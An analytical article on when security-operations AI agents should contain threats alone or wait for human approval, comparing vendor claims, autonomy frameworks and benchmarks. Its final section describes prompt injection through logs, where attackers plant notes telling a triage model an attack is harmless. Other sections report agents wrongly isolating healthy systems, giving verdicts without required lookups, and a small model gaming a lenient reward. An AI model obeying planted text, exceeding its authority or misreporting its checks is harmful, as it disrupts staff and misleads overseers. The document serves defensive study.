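Microsoft's figures are limited evidence for AI agents because they measure attack disruption, which Microsoft describes as "deterministic, policy-bound" controls. These are fixed rules that respond to known attack patterns "without deliberation or creativity". Language-model agents form a separate layer that investigates and coordinates, and Microsoft expects them to isolate devices and contain accounts on their own only later, as customers come to trust them. The three-minute average shows that automatic containment can be fast, but not that a language model should decide when to use it.

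Microsoft also gives attack disruption a "99.99% confidence rating". This may be the software's own estimate before it acts, rather than a measure of how often staff later found that it had contained a healthy machine. If it does mean that 99.99% of containments were correct, a month with 50,000 of them would include about five mistakes.

Blackpoint Cyber, which sells a managed security service, goes further and lets an AI agent contain Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts itself when it detects a high-confidence threat. The company claims that the agent contains attacks in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*. Blackpoint trained the agent partly on years of its own analysts' decisions, and its chief executive says those analysts set the agent's boundaries. The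 announcement gives no rate of wrong containment, so customers can't tell from it how many employees the agent locks out by mistake.

One argument for using a model instead of fixed rules is that some attacks leave traces that also turn up in normal work, so any threshold strict enough to catch them would also catch harmless activity. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of an AI system for cyber defence, compares a language model with a fixed responder, using the same detectors and the same attack for both. In one experiment, the fixed responder ended the attacker's session each time, but the attacker came back and moved to another machine in all three rounds. The model failed to block the first two moves. It had a record of its earlier actions, concluded that they hadn't worked, changed the administrator password that the attacker was using, and blocked the third move. However, one experiment can't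 show how often the model would make such a change when nobody was attacking.

ReliaQuest claims that defenders using AI agents contain threats in four minutes on average, while those without automation take 16 hours. The 16 hours presumably include waiting in a queue, gathering evidence and carrying out the response by hand. An agent could do nearly all of that and still ask an analyst to approve the response. The figures don't show how much time that approval would add, so they support automating the investigation far more clearly than removing the approval.

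### Ask a person before interrupting anyone's work

The case for requiring approval starts with the risk that an agent will correctly identify an attack but choose a response that does more harm than the attacker would have done.

Priyesh Bansal leads identity and security products at the AI computing company Cerebras Systems and previously worked on access management at Amazon's cloud business. In an interview with SC Media, he argues that AI becomes counterproductive when companies "move too quickly from detection to autonomous remediation". An agent may correctly spot an anomaly but lack information about how its response would harm the business. In his experience, the action an agent recommends isn't always the best one, and even a sound recommendation often has to wait while engineers work out what depends on the system and in which order to make the changes.

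Suppose an agent discovers that the password for a company's order database has leaked. It rightly recommends changing the password, but the website, the warehouse software and the invoicing program all use it to sign in. If the agent changes it at once, customers can't order anything until engineers have updated all three. An engineer would prepare the programs first and switch them over one at a time, or might decide that the leak is serious enough to stop orders for an hour. The agent can't make that choice well unless it knows which programs use the password and what an hour of orders is worth.

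*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT services, calls this kind of failure the "wrong change at the wrong time". In its examples, moving visitors from one web server to an identical one is usually low-risk because neither server stores anything of its own, but changing which copy of a database accepts new entries can lose entries or put them in the wrong order. Both changes might appear in an agent's plan as a switch to a backup.

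Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which manages threat detection for more than 60,000 customers, also puts people in charge of the riskiest decisions. He told PCQuest that a person should be able to review, interrupt or redirect any automated response that could affect essential systems or disrupt users. He recommends that companies check an autonomous system's past decisions particularly closely in the first 90 to 180 days.

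Neither Bansal nor Bugal would require approval for every disruptive action. Bansal expects security staff to decide what is safe to automate, and Bugal accepts that some decisions can be automated while a person supervises. Sophos itself closes more than half its cases through autonomous functions. The strict rule is easier to find in actual use than in published arguments. More than half of the AI users in Prophet's survey limited the software to read-only triage or recommendations.

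Companies can give an agent some of the context it lacks. Elastic's agents agreed with analysts far more often once they had personnel data and the reasons for past decisions. A company could add a list of which programs use which passwords, or a calendar of when its shops are busiest. But few companies write all of this down, and the records go out of date. An engineer may also know things from colleagues that aren't in any record, such as that the finance team is closing the year's accounts tonight.

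Approval also has drawbacks that grow with the agent's workload. Attackers often move quickly once someone publishes a working exploit for a flaw, according to CrowdStrike's August report. Of the attacks on such flaws that the company observed in the first half of 2026, 88% came within 48 hours of publication. A company that takes a week to test and approve a patch may avoid breaking its own servers but leave them open during the most dangerous days. It can shorten the wait by preparing, for instance by deciding in advance which servers can restart without warning. Bansal's point about dependencies still applies to the other servers.

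A rule that requires approval only for disruptive actions would also let a triage agent close alerts alone, because closing an alert interrupts nobody. But closing the wrong alert could mean missing an attack, so a company that wants to prevent harm also has to decide how to check closed alerts.

### Let the consequences decide

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist writing for SANS, proposes setting an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action. His Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with one row for each job in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox without approval but need approval to delete a message.

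Zeltser divides actions into five classes according to what a mistake would cost:

- **Read:** looking up data. A wrong read changes nothing, although it may expose something private.
- **Write:** making a change that the agent can reverse itself, such as disabling an account or isolating a laptop.
- **Send:** communicating with people outside the security team. Nobody can unsend a message.
- **Spend:** committing money or paid computing. An agent can use up a budget before anyone looks.
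- **Delete:** removing something that comes back only from a backup or by rebuilding it, and perhaps not at all.

Each class then gets one of five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1, Advisory | Recommends an action | Carries it out |
| L2, Supervised | Carries out the action | Approves it beforehand |
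| L3, Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | Acts alone | Audits the results afterwards |

Zeltser argues that the largest increase in authority comes between L2 and L3, because an L3 agent can act without someone approving each action. For each action, he weighs the blast radius of a mistake against how fast someone can reverse it. The agent may act alone only if the company can undo the mistake before the harm spreads.

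The other columns name the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can stop or reverse it, the harm that remains possible, and the events that would make the company reconsider. For the earlier agent that looks for departed contractors' accounts, a company might fill in the row like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Find and disable the accounts of departed contractors |
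| Autonomy | Read sign-in and personnel records: L4. Send a set question to the account's manager: L3. Disable an account (write): L2. Spend: L0. Delete an account: L0 |
| Accountable person | The head of identity management, by name |
| Gate | The contractor's manager approves each disabling; the help desk can re-enable an account at any hour |
| Residual risk | A contractor who still works there can't sign in, or a scheduled job using the account fails months later. The agent has no permission to change service or emergency accounts |
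| Reevaluation trigger | The help desk re-enables two accounts in a quarter; the company changes the model; the row expires after six months |

At this level, the agent can gather evidence without approval, but it needs a manager's agreement to disable an account. If it makes hardly any mistakes for six months, the company might move it to L3 for contractors whose contracts ended at least a month ago. Zeltser wants agents to earn autonomy this way and keep it only until a set date. The company would also decide again when the model is updated, because the good record came from the previous version.

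A company can also make an action safer and then grant the agent more autonomy. In Zeltser's phishing example, the agent moves suspicious messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, so it no longer needs approval for routine removals. Similarly, an agent that cleans up identities could disable accounts and leave deletion to a person.

Bugal describes a similar compromise for attacks in progress. While analysts investigate, software might stop a suspicious process from reaching other machines or prevent a user from opening new sessions. This may temporarily hold up legitimate work, but some organisations prefer a reversible precaution to letting a possible attack continue. The compromise also addresses part of the speed argument, since a company can act within seconds without taking the most disruptive action.

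Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the software company Dariel, also wants to "automate according to consequence", as IT-Online reports. He would let an agent gather evidence or isolate a single endpoint with little or no approval. He would give it less freedom as actions become harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who can access what, and he would forbid some actions altogether. He thinks people should use their judgement to set these thresholds and approve the decisions that matter most. If they have to approve every step, the delay that automation was meant to remove comes back.

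Slankamenac says business leaders have to decide which processes can tolerate an agent acting immediately, and accept that "maybe one or two percent" of those actions will be false alarms that somebody has to reverse by hand. At that rate, an agent that isolates 500 laptops a year would isolate five to ten healthy ones, which seems bearable if each employee gets the laptop back within an hour. The figure illustrates what leaders might accept and is not a measured error rate. It is at least 100 times the error rate that Microsoft's 99.99% would imply on the most favourable reading.

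A percentage also doesn't show how serious each mistake was. Wrongly isolating ten laptops is a nuisance, but wrongly isolating nine laptops and the payment server could be a disaster. Zeltser's classes have the same weakness if a company uses them alone, because isolating a laptop and isolating the payment server both count as writes. The company has to use his blast radius test to distinguish them, and somebody has to keep an accurate list of which machines matter most.

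The consequence of an action can also depend on how many times the agent takes it. Disabling one account is easy to reverse, but an agent that disables 400 in a minute stops the company working, even if the help desk could restore each one with a click. A sensible row would therefore limit how many accounts the agent may disable in a day. Slow failures, like the one in the payroll example, are harder to classify because staff can in theory reverse the change but don't learn of the mistake in time.

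### Let the model choose only from a fixed list

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the model can do, whereas the views so far mostly concern when a person should step in. It proposes that the model choose an action from a closed list, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supply the target. Ordinary software then checks the request and writes the command. Three of the four authors work at Clone Systems, a security company, so they too have a commercial interest in the subject.

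Their argument begins with prompt injection. An attacker writes part of what the agent reads, such as the username in a failed sign-in or the contents of a web request, and may use it to steer the model's recommendation. If the model can also write its own commands, the attacker may be able to run almost anything on the company's machines. If it can only choose from a closed list of actions, a manipulated model can still choose the wrong action or target, but it can't write a command that wipes a disk.

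Koutidis and colleagues sum up their advice on large language models (LLMs) as "keep the LLM at the periphery of a deterministic system, never at its centre". They point out that standards for factories and power plants already limit automatic containment to actions that operators have vetted, because a wrong command can stop physical equipment.

*PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of defensive agents, argues that an attacker benefits even from partial success, whereas a defender has to explain why an agent's conclusion was allowed to change a live system. The library therefore puts a checked step between the conclusion and the change. It produces a record in a set format that shows which agent reached the conclusion, and the security team can audit, escalate or reject it.

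This approach can be used at several levels of autonomy. Elastic's isolation feature works this way with or without an analyst watching. Microsoft's attack disruption is stricter because fixed controls also decide when to act. In addition to the list, Koutidis and colleagues recommend that a person approve the model's choices or that the system act only after a delay, partly because their safety checks are too slow for immediate decisions.

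Slankamenac applies the same principle to permissions. Like Microsoft, he wouldn't rely on the prompt to enforce an important rule, such as never disabling a privileged account without approval. He says the agent shouldn't have permission to disable such accounts unless the workflow includes an approval step. Limiting what the agent's identity can access works well with the closed list, which restricts the requests the model can make.

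Checks of this kind catch malformed requests but often miss unwise ones. Software that checks only the action and the format of the name will carry out a request to disable the chief engineer's account. To prevent this, the company has to add a rule about that account or have a person review the request. Each such rule encodes some of the business knowledge that Bansal says agents lack. Somebody still has to know that the chief engineer matters and keep the rule up to date.

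A short list also suits containment better than patching or reconfiguration. Containment needs only a few actions, most of which work the same way on every machine. Patching and reconfiguration involve many programs and settings, so an endpoint hygiene agent needs either a much longer list or more approvals. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours containment for this reason. A longer list gives the agent more useful responses but also more ways to do harm if it is manipulated.

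In the *BlueSTAR* experiment, the fixed responder repeated itself while the model adapted. This doesn't count against fixed lists, because the fixed responder had no choice of actions. A model that chooses from a list can notice that the attacker has returned and pick a stronger action, provided that an engineer included one. If an attack calls for an action that isn't on the list, the agent has to escalate to a person.

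### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether waiting for approval does more harm than acting wrongly. Suppose an agent asks to isolate 100 machines over a year, of which 90 are under attack and 10 are healthy. If each attack does an extra 20 hours' worth of damage while the agent waits, waiting adds 1,800 hours' worth of damage in total.

If the machines are laptops and each wrong isolation stops one employee from working for an hour, approval can save 10 hours at most, so the agent should act at once. If they are servers and each wrong isolation stops 400 people from working for an hour, approval can save up to 4,000 hours, more than the 1,800 lost by waiting. Saving all 4,000 would require the approver to catch every mistake. An approver who caught a quarter of them would save only 1,000 hours, which is less than the time lost by waiting.

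These numbers are invented, and an attack on a server would probably do more damage per minute than one on a laptop. The general rule is that acting at once is cheaper when

p × D > c × (1 − p) × W

where p is the share of the agent's requests that concern real attacks, D is the extra damage from waiting, c is the share of mistakes that an approver catches, and W is the cost of a wrong containment. Supporters of immediate containment tend to think that D is large. Bansal's argument is that W can be large and that the agent can't see it. Zeltser and Slankamenac would work out the answer separately for each kind of action.

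The agents' accuracy, p, is the hardest value to get from the vendors' claims, which are mostly about speed. Containing an account in 21 seconds is valuable if the agent is nearly always right, but an agent that is wrong one time in five would mainly lock legitimate users out faster. The formula also leaves out attacks that the agent wrongly dismisses as harmless. The agent never asks to contain these, so requiring approval for containment doesn't catch them.

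Accuracy on ordinary alerts may also be misleading if an attacker can influence what the agent concludes. An agent that is right 99% of the time could still miss a real intrusion because the intruder planted text that misled it. The easier such manipulation is, the stronger the case for a closed list over letting a model act alone on the evidence it reads.

The harm from a mistake depends on how quickly the company can recover. Microsoft's release button and Zeltser's quarantine both help only if somebody notices the error and the undo function still works. If recovery usually takes minutes, it is reasonable to accept Slankamenac's 1 or 2% in exchange for speed. If a wrong change could cut staff off from the tools they would use to reverse it, a company should be much more cautious about letting agents make that kind of change alone.

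Requiring approval is worth the delay only if approvers catch a good share of the wrong actions. An analyst who sees a confident recommendation late in a long shift may approve it without checking it. In that case, approval slows the work and adds little protection, and the company would do better to have the analyst review fewer, more dangerous actions.

Limits on permissions and actions must also be enforced. Zeltser's levels offer little protection unless the agent's tools enforce them, and a closed list protects a company only if the agent has no other way to reach its systems. An agent that is supposed to disable accounts only through a checked workflow is still dangerous if it also holds an old administrator password that lets it bypass that workflow.

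## Whether agents judge well enough to act

An agent that handles alerts can miss an attack by closing an alert about a real one, or make a wrong containment by cutting off a healthy machine, account or domain. A low rate of one mistake means little without the rate of the other, because an agent could avoid missed attacks by isolating every machine with an alert, or avoid wrong containments by closing every alert.

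A single accuracy figure is even less informative, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them concern real attacks. An agent catches 98% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 alerts. If it isolates the system behind every alert it flags, it isolates about 10 systems under attack and 20 healthy ones. About two-thirds of its interventions are therefore mistakes, even though it classifies 98% of the alerts correctly. An agent that closed all 1,000 alerts unread would be 99% accurate and miss every attack.

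In the formula for when to act without approval, p is the share of an agent's requests that concern real attacks, and here it is only about one third. To raise it to nine in ten, the agent would have to mistakenly flag no more than about one in 1,000 harmless alerts. The same agent would have a much higher p if more of the alerts were attacks. If 180 of the 1,000 alerts were attacks, it would correctly contain about 176 systems under attack and wrongly contain about 16 healthy ones.

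### How often agents close real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent receives one alert and has to find the evidence itself. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They then sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised, 225 of which came from the attack. The agent could search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the logs, and look for unusual spikes. It then had to close the alert or escalate it.

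The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent. All five used GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own answer | about 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result, up to five | about 52% |
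| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes checking questions about its answer, answers them, then revises | 70.2% |

The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct are calculated from the published totals. The simplest design did best, and the worst processed more than six times as much text per alert. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were caught by at least one design but only 32 by all five, so the evidence for most of the attacks could be found.

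Tsegai and colleagues then analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three habits behind the misses.

The agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Across the five designs, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of these (18%) concerned attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after an empty search was about as likely to concern an attack as one picked at random.

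Asking the model to review its own verdicts introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine increased false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 verdicts that Self-Refine changed, the agent had found no new record and had mostly reinterpreted the same evidence.

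The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a closed alert may never be reviewed again. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five designs found fewer records before closing. On average, ReAct made 0.92 searches that returned results before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

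Elastic found a related failure when it tested more than two dozen models on 21 tasks about one synthetic intrusion. Some models gave a verdict on whether a file was malicious without looking it up in VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines. An analyst who reads only the verdict can't tell that the lookup never happened. Elastic therefore marks down any answer produced without the required searches, however plausible it sounds. The ranking of models also changed from task to task, so a model that is good at hunting for intruders may be mediocre at carrying out a response in the right order.

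### How AIDA cuts the misses

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design their own agent, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It splits the work among four roles, which share a ledger they can add to but not overwrite.

1. The Strategist, a model, reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in a round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
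3. The Strategist proposes a verdict and cites the entries that support it. If it has used up its searches, it has to decide on what it has.
4. The Adversary, a separate call to the model, sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It points out evidence that contradicts the verdict, or names something specific that is missing.
5. The Judge, another separate call, weighs both sides. It either decides or sends the Strategist back with a note of what to look for, for at most three rounds.

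The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing, and finding nothing is not enough by itself.

One example alert concerned an employee's successful sign-in to her mailbox. The Strategist found seven sign-ins in three minutes, decided that a script was using her account, and proposed escalating with 95% confidence. The Adversary replied that none of the sign-ins had failed, that all came from one internal address, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

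On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18% that were attacks, and only about 12 of its escalations were false alarms. An average investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. If AIDA kept these error rates with 10 attacks among 1,000 alerts, it would flag about 10 attacks and 12 harmless alerts. More than half of its flags would then be wrong, though it would still do better than the invented agent above.

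The argument between the Adversary and the Judge doesn't explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, and in every case it correctly dismissed a false alarm. It never stopped the Strategist from closing an alert about a real attack. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist caught as many attacks without the other two models as the full system did. The improvement must therefore come mainly from how AIDA gathers and records evidence. The review mostly spares analysts unnecessary escalations, and it did this better with a separate Judge. When the researchers let the Adversary make the final decision instead, false alarms rose from one to nine.

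The test also covers a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, which fired while the attacker scanned a website for hidden pages and weak spots. No harmless alert in the sample came from either rule, so a playbook that escalated everything from them would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody would have known to write that playbook in advance, and on a busy public website the same errors also have innocent causes. Still, the result mostly shows that AIDA can recognise one kind of scan. AIDA missed four of the five other attack alerts, including one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a SOC would care more about an intruder with administrator rights than about another scan.

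AIDA's results on a second recorded scenario are somewhat reassuring. The scenario included password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 alerts (about 6%) were attacks. AIDA missed one attack and raised two false alarms. But both scenarios come from the same family of recordings, so the researchers want tests on data from real SOCs.

AIDA's results depended heavily on the model. It matched its GPT-4.1 results on the 300 alerts when it ran on Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download. It caught 61% of the attacks with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and only 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B, it caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. This supports Zeltser's rule that a company should reconsider an agent's autonomy whenever the model changes.

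Some agents are also allowed to answer "uncertain", as in the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues. No model there called the attack harmless in more than 4 of its 100 runs, and the models called the quiet half-hour malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini, which recognised the attack every time, labelled the quiet half-hour uncertain in all 100 runs. In practice, it would have passed every false alarm to an analyst and left the backlog no smaller. All the runs reused the same two half-hours of logs, so they mainly show how consistent the models were.

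### What vendors' accuracy figures leave out

Vendors report much higher accuracy than these experiments suggest. CrowdStrike claims that the triage agent in its Charlotte AI product is more than 98% accurate. Stellar Cyber, which sells a security operations platform, claims 99.7% for its own. Neither figure separates missed attacks from false alarms.

In ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt missed 91 attacks, about two in five, but raised only one false alarm, so it judged 93% of the alerts correctly. AIDA missed 7 attacks and, by the same calculation, scored 98.5%. Elastic reports a figure close to Direct-Prompt's, roughly 92%, for how often its agents agree with analysts. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures for Direct-Prompt and AIDA might think the two designs were almost equally good.

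CrowdStrike built its agent on years of triage decisions by its own analysts. If it also measured accuracy against such decisions, the 98% is a rate of agreement, as Elastic's 92% is. According to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), the agent's verdicts can trigger a workflow that isolates a machine, within limits that the customer sets. A customer that allowed this on the basis of the 98% alone could, like the invented company, isolate two healthy machines for every one under attack. It could also isolate far fewer healthy machines, if most of the agent's errors were missed attacks.

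In Stellar Cyber's trials, the software processed 138,475 alerts. It closed 64% of them (about 88,600) as false positives, escalated 15% and marked the rest as informational. If 0.3% of all its verdicts were wrong, it made about 415 mistakes. Mistakes that were needless escalations would take up some of analysts' time, but mistakes among the closed alerts would be missed attacks.

Microsoft's claims are even harder to compare with the experiments. Microsoft reports that AI removed half the noise from the analysts' queue in its managed service "with 100% accuracy". That could mean that people checked every removed incident, or only that nobody has found a mistake so far. Microsoft also claims that its agent for phishing reports finds 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone, but this figure doesn't show how many it misses. Portal ERP, a trade publication, adds Microsoft's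 figure of 77% higher verdict accuracy for analysts who use the tool. If that increase is relative, the analysts were right at most about 56% of the time without it. Improving on that is useful but doesn't show that the agent could safely close alerts alone.

Microsoft has also published 120 days of operating data on a different agent, which Security Point Break (2026) describes as the first such disclosure by a major vendor of security agents. This agent searches existing incidents for malicious activity that the original alerts missed and adds a new alert to the analysts' queue. Its mistakes waste time but don't hide an attack or take a machine offline, so even excellent results would be little evidence on whether an agent should be allowed to close alerts or contain machines.

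### How often agents contain the wrong thing

ALERT-BENCH stops at the decision to escalate, but *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) lets models act. In each simulated incident, or episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, opens sensitive data and tries to copy it out. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The attacker keeps advancing while the agent investigates.

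Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each. They contained 85% to 100% of the right targets, so they usually recognised the threat, but they also contained something healthy in 72% to 97% of episodes. He later published lower rates of this error for the same four models, from 45% to 82.5%. *Frontier Security Agents Lack Restraint* (2026) extended the comparison to eight models. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

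| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of the episodes in which it acted that included a wrong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
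| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% |

These percentages are shares of episodes, not of containments. A rate of 82.5% means that 33 of the model's 40 episodes included at least one wrong containment, usually alongside the correct action. In the four-model test, the average was between 1.15 and 1.40 wrong containments per episode. (Barnes calls this average the "blast radius", a narrower meaning than the usual one.) Every episode contained a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would isolate machines when there is no attack.

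GPT-5.2 tended to mistakenly isolate the machine an attacker would typically move to next, and to block harmless domains with names such as "billing" and "hr-portal". Barnes thinks the model was following habits from its training instead of the evidence in front of it. He found that it made 62.5% of its containments before looking up any trustworthy evidence about the target. His explanation is plausible for GPT-5.2 but can't account for all mistakes like these. Sonnet 4.6 looked for such evidence before 72% of its containments, more than any other model, and still contained something healthy in nearly every episode.

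The models with the fewest wrong containments got there partly by doing nothing. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage, copying data out, in all 15. OpenSec's scoring doesn't penalise that. It subtracts half a point for each wrong containment, up to a cap, and adds a point for each right one. Barnes chose this scoring to measure overreaction first, but a low rate of wrong containment in the table therefore doesn't show that a model defends well.

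The scoring worked badly when Barnes used it to train a small model. Penalties were capped and inaction carried none, so the model could easily gain points by containing more things. It made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes and contained fewer than half of the right targets. A company that trains or tunes an agent on its own incident records could make the same mistake if it rewards successful containments and barely penalizes needless ones.

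The set-up may explain some of the overreaction. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to try them all. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Barnes limited each reply to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) and didn't switch on the models' extended reasoning. Every scenario also contained text planted to mislead the agent, which may have caused some of the wrong containments. The results are also too rough for small differences in the table to mean anything, since the rates for the same four models fell by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points between the two sets of figures.

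Newer models aren't necessarily more restrained. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 overreacted far more often than Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model from the same company. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests two even newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on security work, but in its defensive test they answer questions about attack logs. A model can answer such questions well and still isolate the wrong server, as the OpenSec models did after correctly finding the threat.

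### What disruption costs compared with an attack

A count of wrong containments doesn't show how much harm each one does. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the harm from both kinds of mistake. The researchers, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, ran their tests on the agency's cyber range, a network built for security exercises. It contained 37 virtual machines, including a payroll server, a mail server and staff computers on which simulated employees sent emails and opened files. An automated attacker had two hours to break in.

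One of the three automated defenders followed a fixed rule and acted against anything that showed a sign of attack. The other two were trained by trial and error in a simulation, one of them with false alarms and missed signals included. None was a language model. Every 30 seconds, the software checked for new alerts, and the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job through a dashboard and a simple web form.

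Each machine had ratings for how much it mattered to keep its data safe and to keep it running. A defender collected cost points for as long as the attacker controlled a machine, and also for as long as a machine was unavailable because of the defender's own action. The focused attacker headed for the payroll server, while the wide-ranging one chose its targets more randomly. With simulated employees at work, the average costs were:

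| Defender | Attack cost, focused attacker | Disruption cost, focused attacker | Total, focused attacker | Total, wide-ranging attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

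All three automated defenders held back the focused attacker better than the people did, but they did worse overall because they shut down so much else. The best of them prevented 1,228 points of attack damage and caused 4,157 points of disruption, so the company would have been better off without it. Against the wide-ranging attacker, which did far more damage when nobody intervened, the same defender was better than none. The other two still led to more total harm than doing nothing, and the total for the people was about a third of that for the best automated defender.

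False alarms accounted for much of the difference. When no simulated employees were working, the defender that had practised with false alarms lost 3,214 points against the focused attacker. With ordinary office activity, it lost 5,812, because it responded to alerts which that activity set off. Practising with false alarms did help, since the defender trained without them lost more than twice as many points. But the people were much better at leaving harmless activity alone.

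The comparison with people rests on only five participants, three against the focused attacker and two against the other. The test also penalized mistakes heavily because defenders could not reverse either defensive action, so a machine shut down in the first ten minutes kept adding to the penalty until the end. In a company where the help desk can release a laptop within the hour, mistaken containment would do less harm. The totals also depend on the ratings, which put a high value on keeping machines running. The results don't show how a language model would have scored, though OpenSec suggests that many also act on too much.

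Nyberg and colleagues originally let defenders remove a user account. The attacker usually took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and removing that account broke the machine, so the researchers dropped the action before the tests. A defender that picked the compromised account would have identified the right target and still caused an outage, much as Bansal fears.

The first version of isolation also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what the attacker was doing there. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the defender assumed they had worked. The simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. An agent that judges an incident correctly can still be wrong about what its own actions have done, unless something checks the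 result.

### Accounts and devices outside an attack

None of these experiments tests an agent that cleans up unused accounts or keeps devices patched, and the vendors' accuracy figures cover only alerts. The closest evidence on identity changes is the broken root account, which comes from a response to an attack. According to an opinion column in SC Media, identity products still have trouble reliably removing a service account, let alone an AI agent's access, but the column offers no measurements.

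Results on alerts don't carry over easily to account cleanup. Unused accounts are much more common than attacks, so a smaller share of the agent's actions would be mistakes. If 300 of a company's 1,000 accounts are unused, an agent with the 98% and 2% rates from the opening example would disable 294 of them and 14 accounts that somebody needs. That is about one mistake in every 22 accounts disabled, instead of two in three. But the mistakes will probably tend to fall on accounts that only look unused, such as the yearly payroll account and the emergency accounts.

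To catch those mistakes, a test of a cleanup agent would have to replay at least a year of sign-ins, hide the later months from the agent, and count both the needed accounts it disabled and the unused ones it left open. A test of a patching agent would have to use machines with the mix of old and new software found in real companies, and compare how many machines an update breaks with how many stay exposed while the agent waits.

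## Whether attackers can steer agents through the data they read

An attacker can write text for a triage agent to read without breaking into anything, because the logs the agent reads include text supplied by outsiders. A company's web server logs the address each visitor requests and the name their browser reports, and the visitor can put almost any words in either. When a sign-in fails, the log may keep the username exactly as typed.

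Prompt injection also threatens AI products that read web pages or documents, but there the attacker has to plant the text and wait for a model to find it. Security systems log hostile traffic on purpose. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single web request can carry both an attack and a note telling the model that the attack is harmless. The note can still reach the model if the firewall blocks the request, because the firewall logs what it blocks.

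Attackers can use sources other than web logs to steer agents. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists error trackers, fraud alerts, support tickets and the mailboxes where employees report phishing.

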